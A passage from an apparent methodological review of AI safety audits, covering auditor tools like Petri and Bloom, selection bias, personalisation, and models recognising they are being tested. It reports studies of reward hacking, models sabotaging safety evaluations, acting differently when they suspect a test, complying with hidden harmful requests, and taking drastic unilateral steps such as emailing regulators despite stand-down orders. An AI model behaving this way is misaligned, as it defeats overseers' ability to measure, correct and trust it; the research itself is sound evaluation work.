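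The published checks on Bloom are encouraging but small. According to Rubinlake, a website that summarises the tool, Anthropic compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most closely. The 40 transcripts cover several behaviours, so they are too few to estimate a judge's error rates for any one behaviour. In another check, Bloom distinguished ordinary models from versions prompted to have a particular quirk for nine quirks out of ten. The exception was self-promotion, but a manual review found that the ordinary model behaved much like the prompted one, so Bloom may have been right not to separate them.

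Bloom gives a true rate if the researcher counts every scenario, including those where the behaviour didn't appear. In the notation of the first section, this rate is R(*D*), where *D* is a set of scenarios that a model wrote to bring out the behaviour, rather than ordinary traffic. The rate depends on the settings used to generate the scenarios, so Meridian Labs asks researchers to publish the full configuration with their results.

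### Why hits disappear on a second run

Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 2% chance of producing the behaviour. She will see the behaviour about 20 times. Those 20 prompts are no more likely to produce it again than the other 980, though she might think they are after reading the transcripts. If she runs each of the 20 once more, she will see the behaviour only 0.4 times on average.

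Other sets of prompts would give the same first result for a different reason. In these invented examples, the researcher reruns each hit once.

| Chance of the behaviour | Hits on the first pass | Hits when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for all 1,000 prompts | 20 | 0.4 |
| 80% for 10 prompts, 1.2% for 990 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 80% for 25 prompts, none for 975 | 20 | 16 |
| 100% for 20 prompts, none for 980 | 20 | 20 |

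A prompt with probability *p* gets in with probability *p* and then produces the behaviour again with probability *p*. The expected rate among rerun hits is therefore

rate on rerun = Σ*p*² ÷ Σ*p*

where both sums cover all the prompts tried. If every prompt has the same *p*, this equals *p*. The more the prompts differ, the further it rises above the average.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the auditor tries each of the 1,000 prompts up to ten times and stops at the first hit, about 183 prompts will produce the behaviour, although each still has a 2% chance per attempt. Rewinding a conversation until the behaviour appears can have a similar effect.

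Errors by the judge can also create false hits. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies will flag about 30 in 1,000. If the errors are random, rerunning those 30 prompts to get fresh replies will produce only about one more flag. If the judge wrongly flags the replies to a particular prompt every time, rerunning the prompt will not help, and someone has to read the replies.

### Freezing the prompts

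The remedy is to separate searching from measuring. The researcher ends the search, freezes the prompts it found and runs them again on every model, collecting new replies. The report should give the number of prompts the researcher tried, the number that brought out the behaviour, and how often the frozen prompts did so on each model. This last rate is an unbiased estimate for those prompts, but it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

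Comparing two models is unfair if the search for prompts covered only one of them, even if both models then give fresh replies. Suppose each model fails every time on 20 prompts out of 1,000, but on different ones. A search on the first model finds the 20 prompts it fails on. When the researcher reruns those prompts, the first model fails on all of them and the second on none, even though the two are equally reliable across the full set. Searching both models and pooling the results would give 40 prompts, with each model failing on half.

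In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a pool of this kind. They were testing ways to stop a model from learning a harmful trait during training, and they worried that unexpected prompts might still bring it out. They used Petri to hold 20 ten-turn conversations with each of four trained models. From each model's conversations, they kept the 50 prompts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, then combined these into one pool. They ran all their models on it, including the original model and others that the auditor had not searched.

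For models trained with two of the new methods, the pooled prompts did not significantly raise the rate of harmful replies above the original model's. The researchers call this "weak evidence" that the hidden triggers are absent or much reduced, which seems right. They chose the pooled prompts for their high scores, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Models that contributed no prompts also had an advantage, since nobody had looked for their particular weaknesses. Each model answered each prompt only once, which is too few times to tell which prompts work reliably.

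A conversation is harder to turn into a fixed test than a single prompt, because the auditor wrote each message in response to what one model had just said. Researchers can replay the whole conversation up to the last turn, but other models then have to continue from replies they did not write. If researchers replay only the user's messages, each model can give its own replies, but a later message may no longer make sense. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing pushback that fitted any reply. An auditor could do the same once it has found a promising scenario.

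### What the auditor has read

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found that an audit's result can depend greatly on the background material given to the auditor. They used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here means making a project's checks report success without doing the work. They also tested for sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

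The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In one condition, the auditor had only its instructions. In another, it could look through a real codebase for inspiration. In the third, it could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and the abstract of the benchmark's paper. Each combination had 20 audits, except one with 18, and the researchers averaged the scores of three judge models. The table gives the mean scores for reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10.

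| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When Grok 4.5 audited a copy of itself, the target appeared almost free of reward hacking in one condition and scored close to the worst possible in another. Across all four pairs, the transcripts and abstract multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 25 (95% interval 12 to 49), while the codebase multiplied them by about 0.28. The reduction came from the two pairs with Grok 4.5 as auditor, because the other two already scored near the minimum.

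In a follow-up experiment, giving the auditor only the abstract produced most of the increase, so most of it did not depend on learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts. The abstract describes coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. It probably gave the auditor the idea of building similar tasks, which gave the same targets a stronger incentive to cheat.

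The researchers also tried five reward-hacking seeds from an earlier study. With these seeds, the transcripts and abstract no longer clearly affected the judges' scores, but a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the scores for sycophancy or harmful compliance. Slater and colleagues don't know why a codebase lowers reward hacking. It may limit the auditor's choice of scenario, or the target may behave better when the work looks real. The section on recognising tests discusses the second possibility.

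### Comparing models that met different conversations

If an auditor gets model A to misbehave more often than model B, A may be more prone to the behaviour, or the auditor may have written better scenarios for A. In Slater and colleagues' sycophancy tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.70 and Grok 4.5 scored 3.35. With the codebase, they scored 4.10 and 5.00. The second gap is small enough to be chance, but a researcher who had run only the first condition would have reported a clear difference between the models.

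Using the same seeds for every model solves part of the problem. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds once on every target, so no model could score worse because it alone had received the seeds about fraud or drug synthesis. But a seed is only a starting point. The auditor still writes a different conversation for each target, and may try a different approach on a model that refuses early than on one that hesitates.

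With a fixed seed set, the overall level of the scores also means little. Anthropic points out that the level depends on how many seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary", and it advises comparing models only with one another. But the models' ranking can also depend on the mix of seeds, as with any set of prompts.

The same model can score differently when the seeds change. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had missed the opportunities, which now came later and among more routine material. Scores from different versions of Petri are therefore not directly comparable.

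Three judges scored every transcript in that study, giving 1,086 scores per target from only 181 seeds and two auditors. As with Messing's prompt wordings, adding seeds or judges cannot reduce the error from relying on one or two auditors. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting a study with several auditors.

How much this matters depends on the claim being tested. Fixed seeds with repeated runs are a reasonable design for testing how well models withstand probing by a particular auditor, since the auditor's adjustments are part of that test. To claim that one model misbehaves more than another in the same situation, a researcher needs to give both models the same fixed inputs. Neither design shows which model misbehaves more with real users, so the section on recorded conversations compares Petri's rankings with those from actual chats.

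## When users, memory and conversation shape the input

A researcher who gives two models the same fixed inputs relies on stimulus control. That condition combines three claims:

1. The researcher knows the whole input.
2. The researcher chooses it independently of the model's earlier replies.
3. The researcher can present it again.

All three hold when a researcher sends single prompts to an open-weight model on their own computer, but each becomes weaker when people use a deployed chatbot.

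The researcher no longer knows the whole input, because the provider adds text that the user never typed, including a hidden system prompt and often personal information. For example, ChatGPT stores notes about its users, and Gemini can draw on a user's search history. The model may therefore receive different inputs when two people type the same question.

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the next input. Suppose a model endorses a false claim 10% of the time, but 80% of the time if it endorsed one on the previous turn. A test with single prompts would give a rate of 10%. If a user makes a false claim on every turn, the rate rises to 28% by the fifth turn and 32% by the tenth. A script like the one Yang and colleagues used fixes only the user's half of the conversation.

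Repeating a trial is also difficult, because users start asking about different things, web searches return new results and providers update their models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they ran tests under the same API model name two months apart, the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

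### The same prompts in 800 accounts

*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared chatbot replies in people's own accounts with replies from the API. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in, pasted 13 prompts into their chatbot and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through stateless API calls, which have no memory of earlier conversations.

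Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or college majors. On all nine, the replies varied more between users than between API calls. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the replies to API calls and 35% of the replies in users' sessions. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

The other four prompts came from two benchmarks, MMLU and a test of moral judgement called ETHICS. On one medical question, the users' sessions produced all four possible answers. However, the researchers chose these questions because their answers varied even through the API, so the results don't show how often a personal account changes the answer to a typical exam question.

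The sessions also differed somewhat from ordinary use. According to the preprint *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), the researchers told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions, so the chatbot may have had more personal information than usual. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in. The researchers asked for a new chat for every prompt, but 4 of the 32 usable chat links they checked contained earlier conversation.

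### Simulated users

Recruiting 800 people for every test would be expensive, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried to reproduce the effect with simulated users, which they call "sock puppets". They put personal context in front of each prompt and sent it through the API. They built this context in three ways:

- The history method adds a random past conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.
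- The retrieval method instead adds a WildChat conversation that is closely related to the prompt.
- The profile method adds a short description, such as a mayor who wants to improve public health in a village, and five everyday facts, such as "I wear glasses."

The history and retrieval methods produced less varied recommendations than the real accounts. The profile method came closer, though it tended to produce more variety than the real accounts. A method could match the variety of real recommendations without matching the recommendations themselves, for example if real users heard mostly about Tesla and Patagonia and simulated users mostly about Toyota and Nike. Wang, Ho and Koyejo accept that simulated profiles would need to match the distribution of real ones, and they released their data so that others can check their own methods against it.

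They also ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users per method. Scores varied more between users with different histories or profiles than between repeated plain runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any plain run. The researchers compare this variation with the 3.7 points separating the first and fifth models on a leaderboard, and conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such rankings.

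That conclusion needs more evidence. The study tested only two models. If personal context lowered every model's score by three points, the ranking would stay the same. A random conversation is also unrelated to a medical question, so the lower scores may come from distraction rather than adaptation to a user.

Another result has a similar problem. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave simulated users with histories at least one answer that was missing from ten plain runs. But ten more plain runs would also have produced some new answers. An answer with a 5% chance on each run has a 24% chance of being absent from one set of ten and present in the next. The article doesn't report how often new answers appeared with plain runs alone.

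### Personal history or a different product?

Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the differences between accounts and API calls to personalisation. But a chatbot app also has its own system prompt, settings and filters, which could change the replies even for a new user. Each participant asked each question only once, so the variety across accounts could mean that the chatbot adapted to individuals or that its replies vary more in the app for everyone.

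In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical benchmark questions to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. They turned off memory and chat history in the apps. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. Repeated runs of the same question were also more consistent through the APIs, matching on whether the answer was right 2.1 percentage points more often.

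The researchers tried to make the APIs behave like the apps by adding versions of the hidden system prompts that circulate online and changing the temperature and reasoning settings, but this did not reliably remove the gap. Providers don't disclose exactly which model version an app uses, so part of the gap may come from the app and the API running different versions.

The gap also depends on the behaviour and the model. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared answers to health questions and found the largest differences in readability, formatting and how the replies engaged the user. Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations in which another model, Kimi K2, played the user. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app. Personal history can't explain either result, because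 the app conversations used ChatGPT's temporary mode. But each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41.

The app alone probably doesn't account for the whole fall from 93% to 35%. The simulated profiles produced at least as much variety through the API, so personal context can have a large effect without an app. How much of the fall personal context caused is unknown. The survey asked ChatGPT users how many memories the app had stored about them. Comparing users who had none with users who had many would be a useful check, because both groups used the same app, but the article doesn't report this comparison.

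### When the users change

Even without memory, a test can become outdated because people start sending different prompts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with a framework called LENS. They divided English prompts from WildChat by time, region and user group, with the groups based on how early people had started using the service and how heavily they used it.

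Sets of prompts were compared using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two sets of texts are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96.

The researchers then trained three open models, with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and their replies, producing 81 models. They tested each model on prompts from a later time, another user group or another region, in 192 settings. They compared its replies with those of an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

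| Difference between training and test | Settings | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's summary describes these results as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". The figure is the average share of comparisons that the models lost, not a 73% fall in performance. A model could lose nearly every comparison by a small margin.

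A change in the prompts also can't be the whole explanation. By the MAUVE score, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than over time, yet the loss rate was twice as high between groups. One possible reason is that some people sent the same template many times with different details. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but an oracle could still have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. A few heavy users may also dominate some regions. Two of the examples from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports. This would affect the time splits less, because both models trained on prompts from the early months.

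These loss rates are a poor guide to frontier models because each of the 81 models was trained to follow instructions using at most about 10,000 prompts, often from a single group or region. Leading developers use far larger and more varied data. Seegmiller and Preum expect the problem to be most common in smaller models with a dedicated group of users.

The changes in the prompts come from users, so they matter for frontier models too. In a small sample, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format. In the notation of the first section, *D* had changed, so R(*D*) could change even if the model stayed the same. A company that measured sycophancy on last year's prompts would need a new sample to know this year's rate.

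### Telling the model that the user is lonely

Personal context can also change the tendency that a test is meant to measure. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions". They then sent the same post as a message from the user, with no instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld its judgement from the user in 27.7% of the cases where it had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. The figure was 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, and the other five models fell in between.

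Only the first version asks for an opinion, so the two are not a true matched pair. A model might leave criticism out of its response to the second version because nobody asked for it. Asking the model to comment on "my actions" in the second version would rule out this explanation.

The next experiment was better controlled. The researchers sent the same message with and without a system prompt that described how the user had been feeling, and compared the replies. Mentioning loneliness raised the share of withheld judgements by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8.

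Even mentioning joy had an effect, so any personal remark may make a model somewhat gentler. The study did not test a neutral remark, such as the user saying they had recently moved house. The difference of about 5 points between loneliness and joy may be closer to the effect of loneliness itself.

Claude's behaviour changed little when the system prompt mentioned distress, but when the user had mentioned it earlier in the conversation, the share of critical judgements Claude withheld rose by 16.0 points. A test that put emotional context only in the system prompt would have understated Claude's sensitivity to it.

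### The same advice for different people

The same reply can have different consequences depending on the missing context. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat slightly less may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

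In one study, a judge model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale of 1 to 7, both with and without seeing a description of the user. The same replies scored about 5 ("safe") without a description and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the description showed that the user was highly vulnerable. For financially secure or otherwise less vulnerable users, the description slightly raised the scores for financial advice.

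A second study put one, three or five facts about the user into the prompt so the models could adapt their advice. For highly vulnerable users, the scores rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below those given by a judge who had not seen the user's description. The results were similar whether the facts were those that users said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and the two lists largely overlapped.

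The researchers did not check the judge's ratings against those of experts. A judge might lower its score whenever a description mentions illness or debt, even if the advice is suitable. To test for this, researchers could have the judge rate replies that doctors or financial advisers wrote for the same vulnerable users. If it rated those replies as unsafe too, the two-point drop would partly reflect the judge's bias.

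### Control inside realistic situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the mid-twentieth century that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In a study of how people judge size, he had an assistant interrupt a student at random moments in her daily life and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. By this standard, 800 users are a reasonably large sample of people, but 13 hand-picked prompts are a small sample of what people ask chatbots.

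Defenders of controlled tests can reply that realistic data often leave the cause of a difference unclear. Wang, Ho and Koyejo found a large difference between accounts and API calls, but the two differed in several ways at once. In the invented conversation above, a researcher could see the model endorse more false claims over time, but would have to control its earlier replies to learn whether its previous endorsement was the cause. This is a strong argument for experiments, but they don't have to use isolated prompts, because researchers can also change one thing at a time in a realistic setting.

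Researchers who recruit users can randomise whether the chatbot's memory is on. Each participant could ask the same question twice with memory on and twice with it off, in random order and in new chats. All the replies would come from the same app, so its system prompt could not explain a difference. If stored memories affect the replies, two replies to the same person with memory on should resemble each other more than replies to different people, and turning memory off should reduce that resemblance. Researchers would have to prevent the app from saving notes about the study's own questions.

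Simulated users are cheaper and can take part in thousands of long conversations. A researcher can also give two of them identical histories except for one fact. But a simulated user that responds to the model, as Kimi K2 did, has the same drawback as an auditor model, in that each tested model gets a different conversation. Researchers also need to check simulated users against real ones, both for what they write and for the replies they receive.

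Researchers can also randomise one feature inside real conversations. They take a sample of conversations and create two versions of each, for example one with a note that the user is lonely and one with a neutral note of similar length. Li, Menon and colleagues came close to this by adding emotional context to real Reddit posts, although people wrote those posts for other people, not a chatbot.

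Using both versions of every conversation also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the model withholds criticism in 30% of 1,000 conversations with the neutral note and in 35% with the note about loneliness. If the note makes it start withholding criticism in 8% of the conversations and stop in 3%, the effect is 5 percentage points and the standard error is

√[(0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) ÷ 1,000] = 1.0 percentage point.

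With the same rates in two separate samples of 1,000 conversations, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

The added feature has to fit the conversation. A note that the user is lonely would seem odd in a chat about a party she is enjoying with friends. The researcher should exclude such conversations before generating any replies, using a rule that doesn't depend on how the model responds. The report should then state which kinds of conversation the result covers.

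## When the model recognises that it is being tested

A researcher can choose every word of a stimulus and still not control what the model infers from it. A note saying that the user is lonely may look planted, and an order to hide evidence of fraud may look like something only a tester would write. If one version in a matched pair looks more like a test than the other, that may explain why the replies differ.

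Psychologists have the same problem with people. In 1962, Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that tell participants what an experiment is about and what the experimenter expects. A participant who wants to help may produce the expected result. Models may do something similar. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to be sycophantic increased their evaluation awareness, meaning their ability to tell that they are being tested or their reasoning on that basis.

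Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better during a test than in real use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks doing so will have no real consequences. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

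Evaluation awareness covers three things that need separate measurements:

- Detection is the ability to classify a transcript as a test when someone asks.
- Verbalised awareness is reasoning in which the model brings up the possibility of a test by itself.
- A behavioural effect is a change in what the model does because it suspects a test.

A model can recognise a test when asked, consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or behave differently during a test, and it can do any of these without the others. It might recognise a benchmark question if asked, never think about it otherwise, and give the same answer whether or not it was asked. It might also act on a suspicion that never appears in its reasoning.

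In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. Williams and colleagues later compared conventional evaluations of GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations, and with recorded conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final reply. They measured detection, verbalised awareness and "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's work is overseen or graded.

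| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming evaluations | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking evaluations | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

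For two further sets of private OpenAI evaluations, the detection rates were 98.9% and 99.5%.

The detection figures show how well GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted. The researchers gave a separate copy of the model each whole transcript and told it to classify the transcript as a test or a real conversation. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations all came from ChatGPT, so the programming tests also differed from them in subject. Real programming sessions would make a fairer comparison.

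Replayed conversations looked as real as the originals, which is unsurprising because everything before the final reply was real. The result is still useful, because an odd new reply could have revealed the replay.

The 26.8% rate for scheming evaluations comes almost entirely from one evaluation. The group contains 15, but about 6,000 of its 10,000 transcripts come from one in which the model can sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 mentioned a test in 43.7% of those transcripts. In the other 14 evaluations combined, the rate was about 1.8%, and in eight of them it was zero. Researchers should therefore measure awareness separately for each evaluation.

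Williams and colleagues also had a monitor model read the transcripts and rate, from 0 to 4, how strongly verbalised awareness influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average for the scheming evaluations was 1.14. If every transcript that mentioned a test had been rated 4 and the rest 0, the average would have been 1.07, so the monitor must have rated some of the others above 0. These ratings are a rough guide at best, because a model's reasoning cannot show what it would have done if it had not suspected a test.

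### Does suspicion change the answer?

Suppose a model refuses more often in replies that mention a test. The suspicion may have caused the refusals, but a blatantly harmful request could also make the model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. Comparing several replies to the same request rules that out. Even then, the suspicion may not be the cause, because a model already heading for a refusal may be more likely to remark that the request looks like a test.

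A model's behaviour can also vary with what it thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from reasoning such as "the user is testing my boundaries". On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning took the first form. A researcher who counted both forms together could find almost no link between awareness and compliance. These figures are also correlations, so the model's interpretation of the test may not have caused its choice.

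Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by inserting or deleting a sentence about being tested in its reasoning, then letting it continue from there. Experiments of this kind on open-weight models have mostly found small effects, but deleting the sentence may not remove the suspicion.

A model can behave differently in a test even when its reasoning does not mention one. Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models they had trained to behave differently in tests. The models used type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tasks that looked like evaluations. The researchers regenerated parts of the reasoning until they could no longer detect any mention of a test. A gap between test-like and ordinary tasks remained, at 7.0% in the main model and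 65.3% in a smaller one. The experiment does not show how often this happens in models without such training.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to weaken its suspicion that it is being tested. The usual method is steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising tests. Steering away from test awareness tends to reduce refusals. This may be because awareness causes refusals, or because the same pattern also contains activity that produces them directly.

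Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate a model's mentions of being tested from its refusals. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning, then held those neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. Before the change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of replies mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. With 5,000 neurons held fixed, 1.4% or less did.

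One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests under the intervention. To see whether this was because it mentioned being tested less often, Feng and colleagues looked at requests where it mentioned no test with or without the intervention. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, its refusal rate on these requests fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

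They then repeated the intervention while preserving activity along a direction known to produce refusals. This let them divide the original fall in refusals into three parts:

| Possible cause of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of reasoning that mentions a test | 4% to 10% |
| Direct effect on the refusal direction | 48% to 57% |
| Weaker unspoken awareness, or other internal changes | 39% to 47% |

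The share for lost reasoning is an upper limit, and its confidence intervals include zero. The last share is also an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness, because other changes could explain some or all of it. About half of the apparent effect of awareness was therefore a direct effect on refusal. This decomposition covers one model, and the researchers could have missed other directions that affect refusals.

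A black-box tester can run a simpler experiment by randomising a cue. For example, the system prompt could either state that the conversation is part of a safety evaluation or contain a neutral sentence of similar length. The difference in behaviour between the two conditions is the causal effect of the cue. This effect may differ from that of the model suspecting a test without being told.

When no such experiment is possible, the researcher can still calculate a worst case, as with missing replies. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of trials, and behaves well but mentions a test in another 27%. If suspicion prevented misbehaviour in all of those 27%, the misbehaviour rate without suspicion would be 29%. The worst case could be even higher if the model also suspected a test in other trials without mentioning it.

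### Showing the whole questionnaire

A model can also recognise a test from its layout. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and gave them psychological questionnaires, either one question at a time or all at once. On a seven-question anxiety scale from 0 to 21, ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 12 when the questions came separately, which would count as moderate anxiety in a person, and 0 when they came together. On a worry questionnaire, its score fell from 80, the maximum, to 16, the minimum.

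When they saw the whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often identified it and tended to give healthier-looking answers. Gemini often kept reporting symptoms even after identifying the questionnaire. On the anxiety scale, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 when it saw the questions separately and 19 when it saw them all at once. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always lead a model to give more favourable answers.

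Recognition is a plausible explanation for ChatGPT's scores, but the two formats also differ in other ways. When questions are asked one at a time, one anxious answer may make another more likely. The comparison also gives only one score for each combination of model and format, with no error bars. Showing the model the whole questionnaire at once, in unfamiliar wording, would help separate recognition from the format's other effects.

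The same study contains a clearer case of demand characteristics. In 100 sessions, the researchers asked the anxiety questions one at a time and varied the therapist's manner. Scores reached the moderate or severe range in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% with one who used a cognitive therapy style, but in none where the therapist was neutral or set firm boundaries. The questions were the same, so the therapist's manner largely determined whether the model described itself as anxious.

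### Making a test look real

Evaluators have tried to make their tests harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes software built on Petri that imitates the setting in which a model would normally work. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two further methods in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*.

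Their first method, critique refinement, spends extra computing power on each step of a Petri audit:

1. The auditor model drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target model explains what would make the draft look more like real use, and the auditor revises it.
3. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

The main version starts from four drafts, revises each one twice and picks one by knockout tournament. The second method, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, so the system prompt and tool descriptions are genuine.

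Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism by showing a copy of the target model two transcripts, one from an audit and one real, and asking which looked more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, the audit would win about half the time. The table gives the audits' win rates in 149 general scenarios and 24 coding ones.

| Target | General, ordinary audit | General, critique refinement | Coding, ordinary audit | Coding, DISH |
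|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every model still recognised most of the audits. Combining the methods gave the highest win rates in the coding scenarios, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The improvement from DISH was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

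The win rates for critique refinement may partly reflect one model's idea of realism, because copies of that model suggested the changes, chose between the versions and judged the final transcripts. However, separate judge models also found fewer mentions of testing in the targets' reasoning, which suggests that the improvement is real. This evidence is weaker for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, whose transcripts sometimes contained no readable reasoning.

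It is unclear whether models recognise a test by its task or by its setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. Ahlqvist and colleagues took genuine tasks from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and had the auditor simulate the rest. Neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so an artificial setting can be enough for a model to recognise a test. The two findings are compatible if models recognise a test immediately when the task is implausible, and the setting matters more once the task is plausible.

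### Realism or a clean comparison

A more realistic audit may no longer test what the researcher intended. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how closely each audit followed its seed instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Critique refinement lowered this score for all four targets, and for GPT-5.5 it fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Only 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. In an experiment with only ten scenarios, using Opus 4.8 as the critic restored the score. Critique refinement also improved realism in the audits that stayed close to their instructions.

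Making an audit more realistic may change the behaviour it brings out, even if the audit keeps its purpose. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. The realistic audits never combined these three conditions, and GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it complied with harmful requests hidden in routine work, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning.

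Neither change shows how the models respond to realism itself, because the scenarios changed too. The same problem affects *Gram*, a study of Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, it found that sabotage fell almost to zero with more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave. Either change could have caused the fall.

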